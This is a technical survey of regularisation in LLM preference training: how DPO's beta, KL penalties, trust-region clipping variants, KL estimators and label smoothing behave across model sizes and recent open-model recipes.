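Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, searched for the best β and learning rate in Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained on about 259,000 comparisons from the Dolci dataset, then repeated a grid of nine settings on 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, starting from the same checkpoints. The score combines eleven benchmarks, four of conversation and seven of fixed skills such as mathematics. The last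 column shows the result of reusing Dolci's best setting on UltraFeedback, on a scale from 0 for the best of the nine settings to 1 for the worst.

| Model size | Best β, Dolci | Best β, UltraFeedback | Loss from reusing Dolci's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 14 billion | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |

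The results give no sign that larger models need a lower β. On Dolci the best value did not change with model size, and on UltraFeedback it rose. But 0.01 and 0.04 were the lowest and highest values in the shared grid, so the true optima may lie outside it and follow a different trend. The results still contrast with those for PPO, where Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model needed a lower coefficient.

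Part of the restraint may come from the learning rate rather than β, because smaller steps also keep a policy near its starting point. In the full search on Dolci, the best learning rate fell by a factor of 20 between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. This does not prove that large models need more restraint, because they often need lower learning rates in pretraining too. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was the highest in the grid at every size, perhaps because those runs had only 469 updates, compared with about 2,000 on Dolci. A high β with large steps may have partly the same effect as a low β with small steps, so the best β cannot be interpreted without the learning rate.

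Settings also transferred badly between model sizes. On the conversation benchmarks, the nine settings ranked similarly at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and similarly at 4 billion and above, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. On the combined score, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's best setting was the worst of the nine at 4 billion. Training the 4-billion-parameter model for 30% of a full run was enough to identify its best setting.

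At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, which means the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's 176-point improvement over the supervised starting point, and the worst settings ended below that starting point. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be noise.

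The loss on held-out comparisons cannot replace judging actual responses. Mahadik and colleagues found that the setting with the lowest loss was, on average, about halfway between the best and worst settings. The reason, according to Kruzhilov, is that the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so a low β with a large margin can give the same loss as a high β with a small margin. He trained two policies, at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, whose losses were nearly identical throughout training. But their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on a conversation benchmark differed by about 14 points.

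### Removing or replacing the reference model

Some methods drop the reference model. SimPO, the best known, compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, and its loss sets a fixed target for the gap between them. Without a reference model, the starting point, the learning rate and the length of the run are the main limits on how far the policy moves. SimPO's β is not comparable with DPO's, and *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched values from 2 to 2.5 for SimPO and from 0.005 to 1 for DPO. Comparing SimPO with DPO does not isolate the value of the reference model, because SimPO also changes how the loss accounts for response length.

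Other methods replace the reference model with a better one, so that it guides the policy's training instead of restraining it. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, trained policies of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters with a variant of DPO that uses only the 40% of tokens on which the reference model differs most from the current policy. Replacing a reference model of the policy's own size with a much larger one raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, from 14.5% to 22.5% for the smaller policy and from 17.9% to 26.9% for the larger.

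The benefit was therefore about as large at 3 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion, though the larger policy also had a larger teacher (33 billion parameters instead of 10 billion). Most of the benefit probably came from imitation, since a simpler method of learning from the same teachers reached 20.3% and 24.7%. The best β for the smaller policy was 0.01, and changing it tenfold in either direction lowered performance by about 4 points. When the reference model is a teacher, a higher β no longer keeps the policy close to its own starting point, so results from such methods cannot show how much a larger model gains from staying close to where it began.

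## Dropping the KL penalty and keeping limits on each update

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed starting model, while a trust region limits how far each update moves the policy from its current version. In 2025 many developers of reasoning models, including some that build the largest open models, removed the KL penalty and kept the trust region. The reward, the length of responses and the training systems changed along with model size, so this shift doesn't by itself show that the penalty loses value with scale.

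### How PPO limits an update

PPO writes a batch of responses with the current policy and often makes several updates on that batch. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Let A be the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. GRPO, the PPO variant behind most of the recipes below, estimates A by comparing each response with a group of other responses to the same prompt. The objective for one token is

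min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A )

where c is the clip range and the clip function moves ρ to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside.

Suppose A = 1, c = 0.2, and a token's probability has risen from 20% to 30%, so ρ is 1.5. The first term is 1.5 and the second is 1.2, so the objective is the smaller one, 1.2. A small change in the token's probability would not change the objective, so the gradient is zero and training stops pushing its probability up. The table shows this case and three others.

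| ρ | A | ρ · A | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Pushes it up |
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushes it down |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

Clipping stops a token's own gradient from moving its probability further from the old policy, but it never moves the probability back. It has no effect on the first update after a new batch, when every ρ equals 1. A clipped token's probability can also still change, because updates from unclipped tokens alter the weights they share.

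A trust region is a kind of KL penalty with a moving reference, the previous policy. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proved that a KL penalty between successive policies gives exactly the same gradient as PPO's clipping, provided that the penalty's coefficient varies from sample to sample, with a jump at the edge of the clip range. The two losses gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks.

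The moving reference cannot limit the total change. If each batch lets a token become 1.2 times as likely, 76 batches are enough for a millionfold increase. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1 caps the increase at a factor of about 22,000 in the ideal policy, however long training lasts.

Clipping is not always enough, even for short-term stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs that trained models from scratch. These runs had no earlier model to stay close to, so the KL penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the batch. With clipping but no KL penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training.

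### Why developers dropped the penalty

The simplest reason for dropping the KL penalty is that a verifiable reward is harder to exploit. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, so there is less damage for the penalty to prevent. In one run he shows, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on verifiable rewards with no KL penalty (β = 0). The reward climbed over about a million responses, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control.

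Developers also removed the KL penalty to speed up learning. Zhipu AI adopted an existing algorithm but removed its KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). According to Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2026), DAPO, a 2025 recipe for reasoning models with rule-based rewards, removed the term to improve performance.

The KL penalty may hold back long reasoning in particular. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, changing the policy can raise its average reward by at most 1 point. The penalty exceeds 1 point when the KL divergence is above 1/β, so at β = 0.05 the ideal policy stays within 20 nats of the reference model. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.002 nats per token. A model that must learn to check its work, backtrack and write at much greater length will probably need to change more than that. This limit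 applies to a penalty on the whole response. GRPO's usual penalty works differently (see the discussion of estimators below).

The last common reason for dropping the KL penalty is to save compute and memory. A frozen reference model has to score every sampled response, and a trillion-parameter copy takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But the largest developers can work around this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training stage with more than ten frozen teacher models, whose weights stay in shared storage until the system needs them.

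*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty (β = 0), the objective makes no reference to the base model, which makes forgetting possible. Lambert and his colleagues measured a related trade-off in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

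Developers can also drop the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model, if something else guards against that model's errors. Wang and colleagues added no KL penalty, and their reward bonus raised the peak gold reward above GRPO's. They used KL divergence only to measure drift and so set the size of the bonus.

### Keeping the penalty, and resetting it

DeepSeek-AI (2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2*, trained a model on reasoning, tool use and general conversation in a single reinforcement learning stage. Reasoning and tool use had rule-based rewards, while a model graded conversation against criteria specific to each prompt. The team kept a KL penalty in the objective but found that different domains benefit from different strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could give better results.

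Another compromise is to reset the reference model to the current policy. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL penalty grows until it can cancel any further gain in reward, and a reset brings it back to zero. The idea appeared early in GRPO's history. The original version measured KL from a fixed model, such as the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, but iterative variants could use the current policy. Periodic resets are central to ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged training. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL solved the performance problem that had led others to drop the penalty, and showed that the penalty still helps to prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable.

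Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the same idea to DPO in 2024. Their trust-region DPO either replaces the reference model with the current policy at intervals or blends a little of the policy into it at each step. Under the DPO loss with β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 30 gives a push of only 0.005, because the policy already strongly favors the preferred response. Replacing the reference model resets the margin to zero and raises the push to 0.05, about ten times as strong, so the policy can widen the margin again.

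Trust-region DPO therefore loosens the limit on total change, despite its name. If the policy reaches a margin of 30 in each of three rounds, its total margin over the original reference model is 90. The best interval between resets probably depends on model size, because in the Pythia experiments with ordinary DPO, the same β allowed very different KL divergences at different sizes. The interval would also have to suit the learning rate, which sets how far the policy moves between resets.

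### What current recipes use

The largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token, so only a fraction of the parameters is active at a time. The table gives both the total and active parameter counts. The entry for GLM-5 describes its reasoning stage.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Reward | KL penalty to a reference model | Limit on updates |
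|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, Lambert's example | 7 billion (all) | Verifiable | None | PPO-style clipping |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Rules, and model grading for general tasks | Varies by domain, weak or absent for mathematics | Clipping, and a mask on some stale responses |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Right-or-wrong verdicts from judge models or other evaluation systems | None | Clipping at 0.8 and 1.28, and a mask on mismatched tokens |
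| Kimi models from Moonshot AI | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | Rules, and model grading for general tasks | None | Squared penalty on distance from the previous policy, later with a token mask |

According to Lambert, Moonshot also left out the KL penalty and the reference model when training the successor to these models. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes that successor as having 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

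Model size does not separate the recipes that use a KL penalty from those that do not, so the bottom rows don't show that the penalty's value shrinks with scale. Small models were also trained without the penalty, both in the OLMo run and in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from early 2025 whose policies ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek kept a penalty in some domains at 671 billion parameters.

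Reward type separates them somewhat better, at least within DeepSeek-V3.2, where the team could do without a penalty in mathematics. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the same KL penalty helped policies when a language model judged their answers and hurt them when a rule did. But reward type does not explain everything either, because Moonshot omits the penalty from its Kimi models even for tasks that a model grades. For those tasks it uses other defenses, such as grading with several alternative sets of criteria so that the policy cannot overfit to one.

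Run length changed as well. DeepSeek's post-training cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining, and its reinforcement learning lasted thousands of steps. A longer run would make a penalty more valuable if the reward is imperfect, but if the reward is reliable, it gives the policy more time to benefit from changes that a penalty would restrict. A developer who drops the penalty has therefore shown, at most, that V was close to zero for one reward and one run length.

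OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the KL coefficients, clipping rules or reward mixtures of their current models. The table therefore leaves out the strongest systems, and their developers may have made different choices from those it lists.

A KL coefficient of zero in the main stage also doesn't mean that a developer has stopped using KL. Zhipu found that training GLM-5 on one objective after another could erode skills from earlier stages. Its last stage repairs this by using checkpoints from those stages as teachers. The policy writes responses, and the advantage of each token is

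log( teacher(token) / π(token) )

This is the ordinary KL penalty with an earlier checkpoint as the reference model and no reward term. DeepSeek merges its specialized models into DeepSeek-V4 similarly, by minimizing a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the policy and each specialist. DeepSeek reports that the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. In both cases, developers of very large models keep a policy close to frozen models, but they do it after reinforcement learning instead of during it.

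### Limits by token and by whole response

Without the KL penalty, the details of the trust region matter more, and PPO's probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, its ratio is 2, so PPO clips it, although its probability has moved by only 0.1 percentage points. If another token's probability falls from 90% to 75%, its ratio is 0.83, which is within the usual clipping range, although its probability has moved by 15 percentage points. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that ratio limits therefore hold back rare tokens, which are often exploratory, and let common tokens change too much.

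*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ratio with an estimate of the divergence between the two policies. The simplest version of its method, DPPO, drops a token from the update if the absolute change in the sampled token's probability exceeds a threshold and the update would increase that change further. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the rare token above would remain in training and the common one would not. Qi and colleagues found DPPO more stable and efficient than GRPO.

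GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, applies the limit to a whole response. It takes the geometric mean of the token ratios,

( π(y) / old(y) )^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens and old(y) is the probability under the policy that wrote the response. If this mean leaves the clip range in the direction that training is pushing, the whole response drops out of the update.

Clipping by response allows a large change in a single token but limits small changes that all go the same way, while token clipping does the reverse. In a response of 1,000 tokens, if one token has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, token clipping removes that token, but the mean is only 1.0004. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, token clipping does nothing, although the response has become 2.7 times as likely. A limit of 1.0005 on the mean, for example, would keep the first response and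 drop the second.

CISPO, from MiniMax, keeps every token but caps its weight. If the cap is 1.2, a token with a ratio of 1.5 still gets pushed up, but with a weight of 1.2. MiniMax wanted to keep learning from rare tokens that redirect a chain of reasoning, such as "wait" or "however", which PPO tends to clip after the first update on a batch. CISPO is therefore a looser trust region than PPO, because a token still contributes to the update after its ratio passes the cap.

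DeepSeek-V3.2 combines token clipping with a rule for whole responses. The training code drops a response if it scored below its group's average and its tokens have, on average, become much less likely since it was written. Good responses stay in, however old they are. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas a bad response that the current policy would hardly ever write can mislead it. DeepSeek found that the rule stabilized some training runs.

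### Mixture-of-experts models and stale samples

Large training systems use one program to write responses quickly and another to compute the updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference can also make the router choose different experts, which may change the probability abruptly. Updating the weights between writing a response and training on it can have the same effect.

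DeepSeek deals with this by recording which experts the model used when it wrote a response and forcing it to use the same ones during training. The team calls this step crucial for stability and has used it since an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Zhipu had a similar problem with the part of GLM-5 that selects the 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to. When that selection was not exactly reproducible, performance fell drastically after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Zhipu fixed this by using a slower but deterministic selection method.

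GLM-5 also uses a mask that drops a token when its probabilities in the generation and training programs differ by more than a factor of two. For example, it would drop a token with a probability of 10% when the model wrote it and 25% in the training program. This mask probably has more effect than the clipping in the reasoning stage, because Zhipu trained that stage entirely on fresh samples. PPO's ratio, which compares two versions of the policy within the training program, should therefore stay close to 1.

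Training agents adds a second source of drift. Tasks with many steps can take a long time, so developers often avoid idle hardware by updating the policy while other responses are still being generated, which makes those responses stale. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comedy of Estimators* with a 4-billion-parameter policy on arithmetic puzzles, at three levels of delay between generation and training, and with a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, at one level. Training was unstable without a KL penalty and stable with a correctly applied penalty with β = 0.005, so penalizing drift from the starting model can also compensate for stale samples. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

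In TMax, instability was absent when tasks took the agent fewer than 5 turns and grew when they took more than 10. Lambert concludes that the main danger for such agents is now drift from the policy that generated the samples, rather than drift from the starting model. This would explain why developers are refining trust regions while dropping KL penalties.

These are good reasons to expect limits on updates to matter more in the largest models. If a run collapses without them, their value is nearly the whole gain from training. But the cause is routing, long tasks and delayed samples, which tend to come with size, rather than the number of parameters. A large dense model with fresh samples might need the limits less than a small mixture-of-experts agent. Qi and colleagues also found that DPPO stayed stable without replaying the router's choices, so a better trust region may partly make up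 for the mismatch.

### Why the same β can mean different penalties

Even with the same model and the same reward, two runs with the same β can be under different pressure, because training code can estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens in different ways. Two estimators are common:

k1 = log( π/ref )

k3 = ref/π − 1 − log( ref/π )

Both estimates are correct on average. k3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of the penalty's value can have the wrong gradient.

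PPO usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Liu and colleagues compare these two uses of the estimate by the coefficient on the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability. A positive coefficient lowers the response's probability and a negative one raises it. The table lists the coefficient for several ratios between the policy's probability and the reference model's.

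| π/ref | k1 in the reward (correct) | k3 in the loss (GRPO) | k1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −99 | 1 |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the reference model and averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise at any β. GRPO's version does regularize, but unevenly. Its gradient is about a fifth as strong as the correct one for a response that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, and more than 20 times too strong for a response that has become 100 times less likely.

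On average, the gradient of GRPO's KL penalty is that of KL(ref, π), which swaps the two models in the intended divergence. The swapped divergence mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning what the reference model does, and penalizes it only slightly for adding something new, such as a newly discovered exploit. In the earlier example, where the policy moves 1% of its probability onto a one-in-a-million response, the swapped divergence is only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.08 for the intended one.

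Shah and colleagues tested the options by training Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on competition mathematics, with β values from 0.05 to 1. Some runs with k1 in the loss became unstable, and every run with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's version, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

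In both stable versions, a lower β also gave better results on mathematics. This agrees with DeepSeek's experience in that domain, but it is little evidence of the penalty's value when the reward is less reliable.

Response length widens the difference. The correct gradient weighs each token by the log-ratio of the whole response, while GRPO's version uses only that token's own probabilities. If a response has 10,000 tokens that each differ from the reference model by 0.01 nats, and β = 0.01, the whole-response penalty is 1 point, which might equal the reward for a correct answer. In GRPO's version, the term for each token is about 0.0001. The practical difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because training subtracts the average reward of a group, which cancels any penalty that all its responses share. Still, a coefficient tuned on short answers from a small model cannot be expected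 to apply the same pressure to long reasoning from a large one.

Stale samples distort the gradient further unless the code reweights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model generated it. DeepSeek-V3.2 includes this correction, which also removes the excessive pull on tokens that have become unlikely. Its KL coefficients are therefore not comparable with those of earlier GRPO recipes, even DeepSeek's own. A comparison across model sizes should report the estimator, where it enters the training code, and the KL divergence each run reached.

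## Label smoothing in reward models and preference losses

Label smoothing acts on the comparisons from which a reward model or a DPO policy learns human preferences, whereas KL penalties and trust regions restrain a policy while it optimizes a reward. One reason to expect regularizers to become more valuable with scale is that a model with more capacity can become overconfident on more of its training pairs, and label smoothing directly targets this overconfidence. Some evidence suggests that smoothing helps larger models more, but it comes from supervised fine-tuning and concerns calibration. Experiments on reward models cover too few model sizes to show a trend.

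### A finite reward gap

Let g be the reward gap r(w) − r(l) between the preferred and the rejected response. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(g). Smoothing reduces its target probability from 1 to 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to the opposite preference:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(g) − ε · log σ(−g)

Since log σ(−g) equals log σ(g) − g, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(g) + ε · g

Smoothing therefore adds a charge of ε for every point of reward gap. The slope of the loss is σ(g) − (1 − ε), which reaches zero at

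g = log( (1 − ε)/ε )

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a gap of 4.6 points for ε = 0.01, 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.1 for ε = 0.25. Beyond that gap, the loss rises and training pulls the scores back together.

Narrower reward gaps also change the later reinforcement learning, which depends only on the ratio of reward to β. At β = 0.5, a gap of 4 points multiplies the odds of the better-scoring response by about 3,000, and a gap of 2.2 points multiplies them by about 81. Smoothing a reward model therefore has partly the same effect as raising β, so a fair test of smoothing requires retuning β. Smoothing limits the gaps only on training pairs, so the reward model can still give very high scores to unfamiliar responses that the policy produces.

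In DPO, the gap is β times the margin m, so smoothing lowers the optimal margin from infinity to log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. With both ε and β at 0.1, that margin is 22, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 3.5 billion. IPO's target margin at the same β is 5, and matching it would require an ε of about 0.38, well above the 0.05 or 0.1 that researchers usually try.

### Overconfidence or wrong labels

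Researchers justify label smoothing in two ways. It prevents overconfidence even when every label is right, and it accounts for wrong labels, with ε as an estimate of the fraction that are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) showed that treating ε literally as the rate of wrong labels leads to a very different loss.

They assume that annotation errors flip each label with probability ε. Applying the smoothed loss to DPO gives conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. Its average over noisy labels does not equal the ordinary loss on clean labels, so it is biased. Their alternative, robust DPO, removes the bias by subtracting the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

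loss = ( (1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w) ) / (1 − 2ε)

L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss when w is the preferred response, and L(l, w) is the loss with the label reversed. For a single pair, the robust DPO loss reduces to −log σ(g) − g · ε/(1 − 2ε), where g is the implicit reward gap between w and l. The second term lowers the loss as g grows, unlike the term that conservative DPO adds, which penalizes a wide gap.

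Which loss works better depends on whether the model memorizes individual labels. Suppose 88% of people prefer response w, which makes the correct reward gap 2 points. If errors flip 10% of the labels, w wins only 80% of the recorded comparisons. A model that cannot tell similar pairs apart has to fit the average of their labels, while a model that memorizes can fit each label separately.

| Loss, with ε = 0.1 | Gap when the model fits the average | Gap when the model memorizes one pair |
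|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | Unlimited |
| Conservative DPO (smoothed) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO | 2.0 | Unlimited |

When the model fits the average, the noise narrows the gap and smoothing narrows it further, but this does little harm because the ranking stays the same. When the model memorizes, smoothing is the only one of the three that limits the damage from a wrong label. If larger models memorize more, they should benefit more from smoothing and less from robust DPO.

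In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found robust DPO more resistant to flipped labels than either ordinary or conservative DPO. They also proved that its shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε)

where d is the number of trained parameters and n is the number of comparisons. To offset a flip rate of 30%, the bound requires 6.25 times as many comparisons. Noise also costs more when d is large relative to n. However, the proof covers only policies that are linear in fixed features, as when training changes just the last layer of a language model.

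Smoothing does little to stop a wrong label from having a large influence early in training. *ROPO* (2024) points out that DPO gives the most weight to pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label, and these are often the mislabelled ones. If the policy favours the other response by 4 points, the ordinary loss gives the pair a weight of 0.98, and smoothing at ε = 0.1 reduces that only to 0.88.

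### Calibration at three sizes of Llama 3

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) give the clearest size comparison in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They studied supervised fine-tuning, where the target is the next token and smoothing spreads a little probability over the whole vocabulary. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the error for that group is 0.2.

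Instruction tuning made the models examined overconfident. When Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on the same data, label smoothing improved calibration most in the 8-billion-parameter model and least in the 1-billion-parameter model. When the largest model was trained on a Tülu 3 mixture, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduced its calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0.050 to 0.012. Accuracy barely changed, from 65.1% to 64.6%.

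Huang, Lu and Zeng explain the trend by a limit on how confident a small model can be. A language model's last layer turns a hidden vector of D numbers into one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. If the layer's weights and the vector's entries are bounded, the combined size of the scores is at most ρ√D, where ρ depends on those bounds. The model is most confident when one token has a high score and all the others have equal low scores. The probability of that top token is then about

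1 / ( 1 + V · exp(−ρ√D) )

A larger hidden vector raises this maximum, and a larger vocabulary lowers it because more tokens share the remaining probability. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.25 and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Hidden size D | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 39% |
| 3 billion | 3,072 | 89% |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 98.6% |

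Smoothing can only lower confidence, so it cannot help a model that is not confident enough.

Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, is an exception in their results. Its vocabulary is twice as large as Llama 3's and its hidden size is only 2,304, so it should be among the least confident models. Yet smoothing cut its calibration error on MMLU from 0.341 to 0.020, a much larger improvement than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to logit capping, which limits large scores to a fixed range. But by their own formula, capping should have the opposite effect, because smaller scores should reduce the highest possible confidence.

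The explanation also does not apply to reward models. A reward model chooses between two responses, not among 128,000 tokens, and with only two options the same bounds would let even the smallest model be more than 99.999% confident. So the Llama results are evidence that smoothing becomes more valuable for next-token calibration as models grow, but they give little reason to expect the same trend in preference quality.

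### Smoothing in reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examined which comparisons benefit from smoothing. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each in a different random order, and averaged the ten reward gaps between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. Many of these labels are probably wrong. On held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, but only 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps.

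The effect of smoothing varied with the kind of pair:

- On the tenth of pairs with the most negative gaps, smoothing reduced the harm from wrong labels, as did simply reversing the labels.
- On ambiguous pairs, with gaps near zero, it had almost no effect.
- On the tenth with the widest gaps, ordinary training drove the training loss to nearly zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Smoothing prevented this and significantly improved the reward model.

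The improvement on pairs with the widest gaps favours the overconfidence justification, since few of those labels are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues think these pairs contain simple surface patterns, which a reward model learns instead of more general features.

They also trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in the run. With reward models trained on corrected or smoothed labels, it rose steadily. Better handling of labels may therefore reduce the need for a KL penalty. The smoothed version also included a separate change to the loss that widened the gaps on clear pairs, so its steadier rise can't be attributed to smoothing alone. Every model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters.

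*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested label smoothing at two model sizes. Its reward model takes both responses and outputs "A" or "B", and the probability of that answer is the reward. The table gives accuracy without smoothing and with ordinary smoothing at ε = 0.1, before any of GRAM's other changes.

| Test | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data | 65.3% → 66.2% | 66.8% → 67.9% |
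| RewardBench | 78.8% → 79.0% | 80.0% → 80.7% |
| HHH-Alignment | 77.2% → 78.1% | 80.3% → 79.5% |

The 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly more on two tests, but its score fell on the third. With about 3,000 RewardBench comparisons, each of those scores has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so these differences do not establish a trend. There seems to be no published sweep of smoothing strength across several reward model sizes, and this table is the closest substitute.

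Wang, Gan and colleagues nonetheless call smoothing critical to GRAM. They first train the model to write pairs of responses, without preference labels, and then fine-tune it on comparisons with a version of smoothing that moves probability only between the two answers. At 3 billion parameters, this version raised GRAM's RewardBench accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6%, while ordinary smoothing raised it to 82.5%. Removing the first training stage had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on the same benchmark by 3.9 points.

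Accuracy peaked at ε = 0.01 on data like the training set, but at ε = 0.1 on RewardBench, which differs more from the training data. A developer who tuned ε on held-out comparisons from the training source would therefore choose too little smoothing for a policy whose outputs will move away from that data.

Small differences in reward model accuracy can also lead to larger differences in the final policy. In GRAM's PPO experiments, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.8% with the plain generative reward model and 8.8% with ordinary smoothing. The training code standardized the rewards, so the improvement did not come merely from smoothing shrinking the scores. But this is a single comparison with an 8-billion-parameter policy, so it doesn't show how the gain changes with model size.

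Label smoothing brought only marginal gains in an earlier study, *B-Pref* (2021), in which Lee, Smith and colleagues learned rewards for simulated robots from artificial teachers, some of which gave the wrong label 10% of the time. The smoothed targets were 0.95 and 0.05. On a harder walking task, however, labelling equally good behaviours 0.5 worked better than forcing the teacher to choose one, so softer labels helped where the preference was uncertain. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) smooths only the most confident targets, because smoothing everything can make harmless responses look harmful.

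Label smoothing may also provide some of the same benefit as early stopping. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a music reward model on machine-made labels and then on human ones. Smoothing the machine-made labels and shortening the first stage together raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the instructions. With smoothing, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 75.3% from 2,000 to 20,000 steps, whereas without it accuracy depended more on when training stopped.

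### How label noise interacts with size

If larger reward models memorize more wrong labels, flipping labels at random should hurt them more. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models of three sizes without smoothing. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept, as a percentage.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
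|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The plain 7-billion-parameter model kept less of its accuracy than either smaller model on all four datasets, as the memorization account predicts. But the chat version of the same model resisted noise best on HH-RLHF, perhaps because its earlier training had included some of that data. The three sizes also come from different model families. The percentages of accuracy kept understate the damage, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model with a clean accuracy of 65% would keep 77% of it by guessing.

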